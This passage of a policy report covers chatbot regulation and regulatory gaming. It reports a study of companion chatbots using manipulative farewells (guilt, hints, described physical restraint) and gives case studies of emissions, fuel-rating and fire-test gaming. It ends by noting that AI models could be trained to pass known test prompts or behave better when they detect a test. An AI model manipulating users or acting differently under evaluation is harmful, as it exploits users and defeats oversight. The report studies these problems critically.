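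In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently build a companion chatbot that lets people leave.

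The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

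| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

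All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary farewell did, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages in response to the other tactics. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing and found that 75% of those people had said again that they wanted to leave, and that many had stayed to be polite.

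This result also suggests a weakness in break prompts, since a single sentence from the chatbot can keep someone in the conversation even if a prompt persuades them to stop. The two rules would work better together.

The participants in the experiments were paid adults in a single conversation with a chatbot they had just met, and even the most effective reply kept them only about 80 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell did. The experiments did not measure dependence or harm. A ban on the tactic would help only people who say goodbye. People did so in 12 to 23% of conversations in three datasets, though in more than half of the longest ones. Still, the result is direct evidence that the tactic overrides what people have just said they want, which is close to what legislators mean by manipulation.

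### How design mandates fail

A company can meet a design requirement without serving its purpose. It can print the "not human" notice in small gray letters, or show it clearly and let the chatbot say in its next reply that it has feelings. Most of the bills that Gluck and Fryc reviewed would require a clear and conspicuous notice, which would rule out the small gray letters but wouldn't stop the chatbot from contradicting the notice. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will fail as cookie banners did. Companies made it hard to refuse tracking, and critics then used people's frustration as an argument against the privacy rules themselves. A company could even cite the off switch in its defense, arguing that anyone who disliked the manipulation could have turned it off.

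A company can also replace a banned tactic with one the law does not mention. If legislators banned guilt and threats at the end of conversations, a company would be likely to try hinting at something the user would miss. In the table, that tactic kept people longest and made them no more likely to quit the app than a neutral reply did. People recognized the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they did not hold it against the company. Companies already have a commercial reason to drop the cruder tactics, so a ban on those alone might change little.

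Broader wording would make it harder to substitute one tactic for another. The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which might cover a chatbot that keeps pleading with a user to stay but not one that hints only once. A rule could instead require the chatbot to close the conversation whenever a user says goodbye. That would cover all six tactics, but a company could move the hint to an earlier message, before the user has decided to leave. The rule might also stop a chatbot from telling a departing user that their work is unsaved, or from giving a crisis line's number to someone who has said a worrying goodbye.

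The third problem is that design mandates can remove useful functions. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, which Brinsa retells, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's law might prevent the chatbot from using what the child said to warn them, because the allergy is health information from a previous session. The law restricts the use of that information whether or not the company means to manipulate anyone.

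The chatbot could still say that the candy bar contains peanuts and that people with an allergy should avoid it. But a general warning is less reliable than a personal one, especially for a young child who asks only how the candy tastes. Legislators could add an exception for safety information, but someone would then have to decide whether a child's eating disorder or a fight with a parent counts, and the rule would lose much of its simplicity.

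Business groups expect larger losses. The Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools that help minors every day. The group has an interest in weaker rules, and a company could keep a homework tool while removing its flattery. But the peanut example shows that the concern has some basis, and a cautious company might find it cheaper to block minors altogether.

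Dignum and colleagues, who support these mandates, concede that users may grow frustrated, find workarounds or turn to unregulated providers. A child who moves to such a provider loses all the protections. As with China's gaming limits, data from the regulated companies alone could make the mandates look more successful than they are.

### Why feature rules remain attractive

The best argument for design mandates is that regulators can check them easily and enforce them from the first day. A tester needs one account and two days to find out whether a chatbot recalls personal information from the day before, and can repeat the De Freitas audit to find out whether it pressures people who say goodbye. If a chatbot did this in 2% of its farewells, 200 goodbyes would have a 98% chance of revealing at least one case. The two people who classified the replies in that audit also agreed almost perfectly,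 whereas graders often disagree about flattery. By comparison, a trial may need thousands of people to detect a small effect on loneliness.

Small companies can also comply with design mandates without running a trial, and they know in advance what the law requires. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that EU consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but the practices spread because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. With a blacklist, regulators don't need to make those assessments for the listed designs.

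These advantages are greatest when the banned feature is itself what legislators object to. When a chatbot pleads with a child not to leave, the plea is the harm, and an inspector can read it. A reminder or time limit is meant to produce a later benefit, and checking that the feature exists cannot show whether the benefit follows. Regulators can also add to a list of banned features as companies find substitutes, and New York's attorney general already has some power to do so, but each new ban will come after people have been exposed to the tactic.

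## How were vehicle emissions tests gamed, and what reduced the gaming?

A limit on how much pollution a car may emit per mile is an outcome standard. For decades, regulators in the United States and Europe tested whether cars met such limits mainly in laboratories. Some companies responded by building vehicles that passed the laboratory tests but polluted far more on the road.

### Why a predictable test is easy to game

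In the laboratory, technicians place the car on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it still while its drive wheels turn against resistance. The car follows a driving cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American cycle, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes, and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour.

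Regulators publish these schedules so that independent laboratories can repeat the test and no company can complain that its car got a harder route. But *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that a company that knows the exact conditions can change how its car behaves under them. Its engineers know how far a car on FTP-75 will have traveled after any given number of seconds. They also know roughly how warm the room will be and when the test will end.

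A modern car can be programmed to use that knowledge because a computer, the engine control unit, runs the engine. It adjusts fuel injection and the pollution controls based on sensor readings of speed, temperature and air pressure.

### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice accusing Volkswagen of using a defeat device, which makes a product behave better under test than in ordinary use. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars fully turned on the emissions controls only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form harmful ozone.

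Contag and colleagues worked out the details from the engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. The documents called the test detector the "acoustic condition", although it had little to do with noise. It worked in three steps:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set ranges, as they usually were, it assumed that a test might be under way and ran the engine cleanly.
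2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. It stored upper and lower bounds on that distance for known driving cycles.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every stored pair of bounds, it could not be on any of those cycles. The software then switched to its road settings.

The detector kept the car running cleanly until it could rule out a test. If it mistook a road trip for a test, the car ran cleanly for longer than the company wanted. The company would have been caught only if the detector had mistaken a test for a road trip, so the detector did not have to be accurate as long as it avoided that error.

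Volkswagen's detector became more elaborate over time. The 2007 versions that the researchers examined checked five distance profiles, and some later ones checked ten. Four versions, apparently released in December 2014, added a steering check to their loosest profiles. The software ruled those profiles out if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from straight for about a second, since a car on a dynamometer doesn't turn corners. California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

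The switch changed fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. Recirculation reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a New York State complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, but Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000. Letting the cars emit more NOx on the road therefore saved the company from fitting an expensive part and owners from paying for a repair.

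The researchers also built a program to look for this detector in other software versions. It successfully analyzed 924 versions and found a potential defeat device in 406 (44%), of which 333 had at least one test profile switched on. This percentage doesn't estimate the share of cars with the device, because the team used whatever versions it could get from tuning enthusiasts and Volkswagen's repair portal. The program took less than two minutes per version on average, far less than a laboratory test.

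It could not find every kind of device. The team found a simpler mechanism by hand in a Fiat 500X. For the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, the software let a NOx-trapping catalyst clean itself on a schedule labeled for official approval tests. After that, it used only a separate "real driving" schedule, which cleaned the catalyst less often and let more NOx escape. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer can work without detecting a test because official tests are short.

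### How road testing exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions. American limits were strict, so ICCT commissioned CAFEE, the engine research center at West Virginia University, to road-test diesels sold in the United States, according to the center's timeline (CAFEE, 2019).

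For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. Two of the cars also went through the FTP-75 test in a state laboratory.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
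| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

Cold engines normally emit more NOx, and the laboratory cycle includes a cold start. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered their NOx results. Car C met the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel could do so. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars, but for cars A and B the differences between road and laboratory results were too large for traffic or driving style to explain.

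The road test revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. The team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Volkswagen engineers did not admit to California regulators that they had used a defeat device until September 3, 2015.

Regulators moved much faster once they knew what to look for. In late September 2015 they added tests designed to catch such software, and by November 2 EPA had issued a second notice, about six-cylinder engines. ScienceBlog reported that the agency alleged these cars used a low-NOx "temperature conditioning" mode during the official test procedure and left it exactly one second after the initial phases ended. Volkswagen denied the allegation at first, but in a *Third Partial Consent Decree* with the US government it admitted that software in both groups of cars could detect when they were on the road instead of in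 a test.

The company eventually pleaded guilty. The EPA lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion over the four-cylinder cars and another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

### Regulators had seen it before

In the early 1990s, General Motors fixed a stalling problem in Cadillacs by sending more fuel to the engine whenever the air conditioning was on. The extra fuel raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories missed the increase because they tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the repair acted as a defeat device. Contag and colleagues report that the company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

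EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement* describes a much larger case that followed in 1998, an agreement with seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo. EPA said they had sold 1.3 million engines that passed the official test and then turned off emission controls during highway driving, emitting up to three times as much NOx. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the official test averaged results from more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. An engine that held one speed for a long time was therefore probably on a highway rather than being tested.

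The engine makers contested the charge. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports that they said the EPA had known how the engines worked. They settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the dispute.

NACAA, an association of air pollution agencies, called the settlement too lenient in published comments. The penalty of $83.4 million was about $64 per engine. The companies also agreed to spend more than $1 billion in total, or at least $770 per engine, but NACAA attributed more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx to these engines in 1998 alone. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths, and that Volkswagen later used the same strategy for nearly seven years. EPA had known since the 1990s that an engine's computer could run one program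 for the test and another for the road, but it still relied on laboratory tests. Those tests did not detect Volkswagen's software, which was discovered only after an outside group paid for a road test.

### Illegal devices and legal gaps

A car can legally pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. American rules define a defeat device as one that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. They make exceptions for starting the engine, protecting the vehicle against damage or accident, emergency vehicles, and conditions that the official test already substantially covers. European rules are very similar.

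| What the company does | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Submits false test data | Hino Motors, according to a US complaint | Illegal |
| Programs the vehicle to behave differently outside the test | Volkswagen | Illegal |
| Weakens the controls on the road and claims an exception | Many European diesels | Disputed |
| Prepares the tested car in ways the rules permit | Special low-resistance tires | Often legal |
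| Leaves emissions high in conditions the test omits | Trucks that idle or carry light loads | Often legal |

The crudest method is falsifying test data, which requires no special software. EPA's *Consent Decree* with Hino records the government's allegation that the Japanese truck maker regularly altered test data for over a decade. The case covers about 105,000 highway engines and 5,700 engines for other machinery. Auditing the original data or independently repeating the tests might have prevented this, but better driving cycles would not have.

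The disputed exceptions affected many more models. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, by an average factor of more than six, according to the University of Michigan. The companies said their devices qualified for an exception. An engineer can nearly always argue that full emission controls put some strain on an engine, so a broad reading of "protecting the vehicle" could excuse most of these devices.

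ICCT (2016) found that the American and European exceptions were effectively identical as written, but that the rules for obtaining one and the penalties for failing to disclose a device differed. An American applicant had to list every device that changed the emission controls, along with the parameters it sensed and a justification. This requirement makes later enforcement easier, because a company that hides a device has broken a rule even if it could have justified the device. But it does not reveal whether a company is lying, and Volkswagen deceived American regulators for years.

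The last kind of gap arises when a test leaves out a common kind of driving. When a truck idles or carries a light load, the catalyst that treats its exhaust can cool below about 200°C and stop working properly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* notes that the US federal test left out such driving. A truck maker could ignore the problem without hiding anything or programming the truck to detect a test, so regulators can close this gap only by changing what they measure.

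### Europe's gap between rated and actual fuel use

Legal gaming may have been the most expensive kind. European cars get official fuel consumption ratings from laboratory tests, and regulators calculate carbon dioxide emissions directly from those ratings. The European Union adopted a binding carbon standard for new cars in 2009, and several countries began taxing cars by their rated emissions at about the same time.

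ICCT compared the ratings with drivers' fuel records and found that the gap grew from under 10% for cars sold in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s. *Self Regulation, Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016), a preliminary draft, independently found a similar result by calculating cars' actual fuel use from records of 27 million visits to Dutch fuel stations. The gap was fairly stable at about 5% before the regulation, then rose to more than 40% by 2014. Every major car maker in Europe showed a similar trend.

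They concluded that gaming accounted for about 75% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy. If a car's rating improved by one liter per 100 kilometers, its owner would have saved only about a quarter of a liter over that distance.

Car makers had many ways to produce such a gap. They could fit the test car with tires that rolled unusually easily, or install a system that shut the engine off at stops, which saves more fuel in the test than on most real trips. The testing facilities were formally independent, but car makers paid them.

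The gap could have grown somewhat without any gaming. If air conditioning adds half a liter per 100 kilometers, it adds 7% to the consumption of a car rated at 7 liters and 11% to that of one rated at 4.5. That effect is much too small to explain a rise from 5% to more than 40%. The gap also began to widen when the rating started to determine taxes and compliance, which suggests that the regulation played a role.

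### Who gains when companies game a test

Reynaert and Sallee also asked why companies had held back from gaming the tests earlier. The same ratings already appeared on showroom labels, so a company could have attracted buyers by exaggerating them.

In their model, a car truly uses $x$ liters of fuel per 100 kilometers, but the company reports $x - g$, where $g$ is the amount of gaming. The regulator cannot observe $x$ and applies the limit $\sigma$ to the reported figure:

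$$x - g \le \sigma$$

A company can comply by reducing $x$, which makes every car more expensive to build, or by increasing $g$. In the model, increasing $g$ is a fixed cost, since a trick that works on the test car costs the same whether the company sells a thousand cars or a million.

Let $\lambda$ be what it costs the company, per car sold, to meet a limit that is one unit tighter. $D$ is the number of cars it sells, $h(g)$ is the cost of gaming and $r(g)$ is the penalty. If buyers can work out the true fuel consumption, the company makes the most money by gaming up to the point where

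$$\lambda D = h'(g) + r'(g)$$

The left side is what a little more gaming saves the company, and the right side is what it adds to the company's costs and penalties. Without a regulation, $\lambda$ is zero, so gaming saves nothing. Under a strict limit, a company with large sales saves a lot. If buyers believe the false rating, gaming also raises sales.

Regulation also changes buyers' interests. Without it, a false rating leads people to pay too much or pick the wrong car. In the draft's simulations, understating fuel costs by 5% leaves buyers €150 worse off per car, and the companies gain that money. Buyers who find out can choose another company next time, and the fear of losing them may have kept ratings fairly accurate in the early 2000s.

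When an emissions limit is binding, gaming also saves buyers from paying for cleaner technology. In the simulations, avoiding a 5% cut in emissions produces a total gain of €500 per car, which outweighs the harm from the false rating. Buyers then have little reason to punish the company even if they learn the truth.

Gaming hurts the people whom the emissions harm. Reynaert and Sallee estimated the lost climate benefits at $1.2 billion a year, assuming damage of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide. Honest companies also lose, and the policy triples the penalty they face for refusing to game when competitors do. These estimates depend on a model of how Europeans choose cars, so they are less certain than the gap itself.

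The draft compares the limit with a fuel tax. Drivers pay the tax on the fuel they actually buy, so a false rating does not help them avoid it. Buyers again want accurate ratings, and companies that fake them lose customers.

### What the later remedies achieved

Europe began phasing in a new laboratory cycle, WLTP, in 2017, with faster and more varied driving and tighter rules for preparing the car. It also began testing NOx on public roads with portable instruments like those in the West Virginia study. From 2021 it required new cars to carry on-board meters that record how much fuel they use.

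Under the road tests, a new diesel could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the EU later reduced this to 1.43 times. The older models in the governments' tests had averaged more than six times the limit. A car maker can still tune a car to the permitted range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, but it can't predict the whole trip second by second.

The meters show that the gap between rated and actual fuel use has narrowed but not closed. In results the European Commission published in 2024, petrol cars first registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel than their ratings and diesels about 18% more, compared with around 40% under the old test. Some of the improvement did not reduce pollution, because a more realistic test gives the same car a higher fuel-use rating, which narrows the gap even if the car burns as much fuel as before.

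Plug-in hybrids did far worse, emitting on average 3.5 times the official carbon dioxide figure, so a car rated at 40 grams per kilometer would emit about 140. The official formula assumes that people drive a large share of the distance on battery power, but many drivers rarely charge the car, so the gap can arise without a defeat device. The EU has since lowered the assumed electric share for newer models, and it could do so with some confidence because the meters had recorded how people drive.

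Inspectors can also make the laboratory dynamometer test less predictable. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a seven-step method that governments and outside groups can use to find suspicious changes in emission controls by testing vehicles, without reading the software. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, who worked with Contag, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

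Measuring real-world conditions does not help much if everyone knows when the measurement will happen. Many official air quality monitors in the United States collected samples only once every six days, on dates that EPA published in advance. In a 2021 study, the economist Eric Zou used satellite data, which covered every day, to show that the air near these monitors was dirtier on the days when they were off. The difference was small, under 2%, but it was largest where an area risked breaking the federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on the days when the monitors were on, which suggests that local governments helped to lower the readings.

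### Pollution still fell

Exhaust standards worked despite the gaming. Economists Mark Jacobsen, James Sallee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that new American vehicles' emissions of air pollutants per mile had fallen by more than 99% since federal standards began in the 1960s, and that the standards caused most of the decline. Gaming wasted part of the benefit, but even the estimate that 75% of Europe's fuel savings were false implies that a quarter were real.

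A rule that required a catalyst or filter in every vehicle, without testing the exhaust, would have been hard to enforce after sale because owners can remove or disable the equipment. EPA estimated in 2020 that Americans had done this to more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, slightly more than the number of four-cylinder cars in the American Volkswagen case. That was roughly 15% of the trucks originally certified with emission controls. Many owners wanted more power or fewer repairs, and factory inspections of new trucks would not have caught them. Chatbot users could similarly turn off a break reminder or paste in an old conversation to restore the chatbot's memory.

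### What carries over to software

A chatbot company could game a fixed test more cheaply than a car maker could. If it knows the prompts in advance, it can train the model to answer them well without changing its other replies. It can also change a chatbot's standing instructions within hours, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. The cost of gaming is fixed, as in Reynaert and Sallee's model, so the largest companies have the most to gain.

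Customers may not punish the company either. Car buyers benefited from false fuel ratings while other people bore the climate damage. Users of a flattering chatbot often prefer it to a neutral one, so many might welcome a company that evaded a limit on flattery. Unlike the climate damage, though, much of the harm from a chatbot falls on the user, and a parent who discovers that harm has a strong reason to complain.

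Outsiders can test chatbots much as the West Virginia study tested cars, by opening ordinary accounts and comparing the replies with the company's test results. Flattery is harder to measure than NOx, because graders disagree about it, while instruments measure NOx in grams both in the laboratory and on the road. An outsider could therefore prove only a large discrepancy. A chatbot's behavior can also vary more than that of cars running the same software, since it may treat a lonely teenager quite differently from a tester and may change the following week.

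On-board measurement of chatbots would be technically easy, since companies already store conversations. It would also be far more intrusive than a fuel meter, which records liters and kilometers, because measuring flattery or dependence requires processing what people tell the chatbot about their health and families.

The largest difference between the emissions case and AI is in the evidence that cheating leaves. Contag and colleagues could read Volkswagen's test profiles because somebody had written them into the software. A language model's behavior comes mostly from training, so if a model behaves better when it detects a test, investigators may find no such code, and possibly no engineer who intended the behavior.

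## What do building codes show about prescribing methods and testing results?

Building regulators have sometimes prescribed methods and sometimes required results to keep out rain, slow the spread of fire and save energy. Both approaches have failed at times. Houses in New Zealand rotted under an outcome standard that officials could not easily check. In England, manufacturers manipulated a fire test to sell combustible insulation for tall buildings. California required energy-saving features in new houses for decades, but the savings seem to have fallen far short of the official forecast.

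### New Zealand's leaky houses

New Zealand's building rules used to prescribe methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with a national code of outcome standards, which took effect on January 1, 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government hoped the change would make the building sector more innovative and efficient.

One clause required roofs and outer walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage the building, but did not define how much dampness was undue. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead call such standards loosely specified. They give the example of a rule that plants beside a railroad must not become a fire hazard. An inspector has to judge whether the plants are a hazard. If the rule instead required them to be at least three feet from the track, the inspector could use a tape measure.

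Other parts of the code set numerical requirements, but nobody could measure the results before officials had to approve the plans. For example, most wall coverings had to last at least 15 years. An official reviewing plans for a new kind of wall had no 15-year record to consult, so he or she had to predict whether the covering would last that long.

Many houses of the 1990s had smooth, plaster-like walls and little or no roof overhang. Builders often fixed the outer layer to the wooden frame without a gap for drainage. Water that got in through cracks or around windows could not easily get out. Builders had also begun to use untreated pine, which rots quickly when it stays wet.

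Vague goals contributed to the failure, but so did a bad prescription. The code came with official documents describing methods that automatically counted as compliance, and in the late 1990s these methods included using untreated pine for wall frames. Two parliamentary inquiries and an independent review blamed inadequate inspection, poor building practices and flawed or misused materials, according to Good Returns' *Govt announces building law changes* (2003).

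#### Who checked the houses

A national body, the Building Industry Authority, wrote the code, and local councils enforced it. Builders could also hire private certifiers, who competed with the councils for work. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* faults this decentralized system for weak feedback. A council that found rot in a new type of wall had no reliable way to warn the others, so they could keep approving walls of that type.

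The government had also relied on insurance and lawsuits to discipline builders, but neither identified or priced the main causes of the leaks. Rot can take years to appear, and by then a small building company may no longer exist. Commerce Minister Lianne Dalziel said in a 2003 speech, *Lianne Dalziel address to master builders*, that she had been surprised by "just how much faith has been placed in the market". The political scientist Peter May argued the same year that the system gave builders flexibility without holding anyone sufficiently accountable for the results.

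Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the failure cost NZ$11.3 billion, about 6% of New Zealand's annual output. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives a range of NZ$11.3 billion to NZ$33 billion. The high estimate assumes that 110,000 homes need repairs or replacement at an average of NZ$300,000 each, and it excludes harm to health.

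Preventing the leaks would probably have been much cheaper than repairing them. The government expected its 2003 reforms to add about 3% to the cost of a new house, or NZ$9,000 for a house that cost NZ$300,000 to build. If repairing a leaky house cost NZ$300,000, the reforms would cover their cost by preventing leaks in 3% of new houses.

*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the system that replaced New Zealand's old one in 2004 as still based on outcomes, but more conservative. Dalziel's plans included a more precise code, more approved methods, more product certification and more competent inspectors. The government preserved builders' freedom to innovate but made it easier for an ordinary builder to follow a known method.

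### How manufacturers gamed England's fire tests

On June 14, 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with plastic foam insulation and then aluminum panels. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily.

English law required only that outer walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", another loosely specified outcome. Under the official guidance, insulation in buildings over 18 meters tall had to be of "limited combustibility", which generally ruled out plastic foam. But Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* describes a "backdoor route", in the guidance since 2005, that let builders use combustible insulation if the whole wall passed a large fire test called BS 8414. The guidance therefore combined something close to a design mandate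 with an equivalency clause.

For this test, technicians build a complete wall more than eight meters high, including the panels, insulation, fixings and fire barriers. They light a large stack of wood in an opening at the bottom to imitate a fire bursting out of a window. The wall fails if the temperature five meters above the opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes.

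The test can reveal how materials burn together, which testing them separately can't do. But a pass applies only to the wall that the technicians built, because a different panel or a wider gap behind it might change the result.

#### What the companies did

In 2013 the insulation maker Celotex renamed an existing foam board RS5000 to sell it to builders of tall buildings. A wall containing the board failed the fire test in early 2014. Celotex added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards near the temperature sensors for a second test that May, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the added boards. In its final report of September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the private laboratory that ran the test, had been complicit. According to The Independent, the Inquiry also found that Celotex had deliberately put the limits of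 the result in the small print of its marketing. Celotex replied that it had since improved its controls and marketing.

In 2005, a wall containing K15 insulation from Kingspan, a competitor, passed the test. Kingspan then claimed that K15 was suitable for any building over 18 meters, whatever the rest of the wall contained. In 2006, it changed the foam's composition but kept using the old result. The Inquiry concluded that Kingspan had "knowingly" created a false market. Kingspan has said that K15 made up only 5% of the insulation at Grenfell and that the builders used it without the company's knowledge.

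Arconic made the panels, which builders could either rivet flat to the wall or fold into trays and hang on rails. Grenfell had the folded version, which performed far worse in fire tests from 2004 onward. Arconic withheld those results from the British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, whose 2008 certificate did not distinguish properly between the two versions.

The combination of materials on Grenfell Tower had not passed the large-scale test. After the fire, the government tested a wall with the same type of panel and insulation, and had to stop the test within nine minutes because the flames had reached the top.

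#### Why the certifiers missed it

The Board of Agrément depended on manufacturers for information and fees. The Inquiry found the Board too willing to accommodate them, and criticized BRE for the same fault. Another organization, representing local councils' building inspectors, issued certificates for RS5000 and K15 that repeated the manufacturers' misleading claims. The national accreditation service, which was supposed to monitor the certifiers, did not examine their work closely enough.

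An architect could therefore find several documents that seemed to confirm a product's safety, even though nobody had repeated the test. Each organization had largely trusted a document from the manufacturer or from another organization. If the original report is misleading, having more people rely on it adds no protection.

The fees alone do not prove that the certifiers ignored problems on purpose. The Inquiry blamed some of their mistakes on incompetence, and Arconic hid results that even a diligent certifier might not have found. Still, a laboratory that fails too many products can lose customers to another laboratory, and experiments that changed how auditors are paid suggest that this pressure affects what auditors report.

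Concern for one goal can also undermine another. The designers of Grenfell's refurbishment chose plastic foam partly to save energy, since a thin layer of it insulates well. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls this problem tunnel vision and gives the example of American medicine bottles. Regulators required caps that children could not open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so some left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators later tested the caps with adults as well.

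#### The ban and later reforms

In December 2018, the government banned combustible materials, with some exceptions, in the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 meters in England. Builders could no longer get these materials approved for those walls by passing the large test. The ban is a design mandate, but it still depends on laboratory tests, because a material must get one of the two best fire ratings. It is harder to hide a fire-resisting board in a small sample of one material than in a wall eight meters high. However, architects can no longer use combustible materials such as structural timber in these walls, even if they could design a safe wall with them.

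The government promised in February 2025 to act on all 58 of the Inquiry's recommendations, including the creation of a single construction regulator. It decided that this regulator should not also test and certify products, because it would then be checking its own work. In January 2026, the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees work on tall residential buildings, left the government's workplace safety agency and became a separate body. Ministers described the move as a step toward the single regulator.

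### Did required features save energy?

California introduced energy codes for new buildings in 1978. The codes set requirements for features such as insulation and windows, but builders could use a different design if calculations showed it would perform as well. In 1979, the California Energy Commission predicted that new codes would cut energy use in typical buildings by at least 80%.

The economist Arik Levinson checked the savings in three ways:

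- He compared houses built under different codes, adjusting for their size, location and occupants. Without these adjustments the codes would look worse than they are, because newer houses tend to be larger and in hotter parts of the state.
- He examined how much energy use rose with the outdoor temperature. A well-insulated house should need less extra electricity on a hot day.
- He compared the difference between old and new houses in California with the same difference in other states. If strict codes worked, the gap should be larger in California.

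The working paper *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?* reported no evidence that houses built under the codes used less electricity than older ones. Energy Innovation, a policy research group, objected that Levinson had left out natural gas, the most common source of energy in California buildings. The omission was serious because many Californians heat their homes with gas, and insulation mainly saves energy used for heating and cooling. The published version, *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?* (2016), also covered gas and found savings well below the official projections.

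ACEEE, an American nonprofit that promotes energy efficiency, pointed out that other studies had reached different conclusions. In one from 2013, Grant Jacobsen and Matthew Kotchen compared utility bills for about 2,200 homes in Gainesville, Florida, built in the few years before and after a stricter code took effect in 2002. Homes built under the new code used about 4% less electricity and 6% less gas, roughly what engineers' simulations had predicted.

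| Study | What it compared | Predicted savings | Measured savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinson | California houses from before and after the codes | At least 80% of energy use | Well below the projections |
| Jacobsen and Kotchen | Florida homes built shortly before and after one change | Close to the measured savings | 4% of electricity and 6% of gas |
| *Residential building codes do save energy* | California houses built in 1975–77 and 1980–82 | Close to the measured savings | 13% of electricity for cooling |

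The Florida study's question was easier to answer because it concerned one modest change in the code and compared homes built a few years apart, which are more alike than homes built decades apart. But every home built under the new code was also newer, and age itself can affect energy use. In a 2017 study, Kotchen examined many more years of bills from the Gainesville homes and found that the gas savings had lasted but the electricity savings had not.

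The California results also conflict less than they appear to. *Residential building codes do save energy* used hourly meter readings from 158,112 houses in 2012 and 2013 to isolate the electricity used for cooling. If cooling is a tenth of a house's electricity use, a 13% cut in cooling lowers the total by only 1.3%. A study of total electricity use could easily miss that, even though the code had done what its engineers expected.

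#### How a house can pass inspection and still waste energy

The heat that escapes through a house's walls and roof is approximately

$$Q = U \times A \times \Delta T$$

where $U$ is how easily heat passes through each square meter, $A$ is the area of the outer surface and $\Delta T$ is the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. An insulation requirement controls only $U$.

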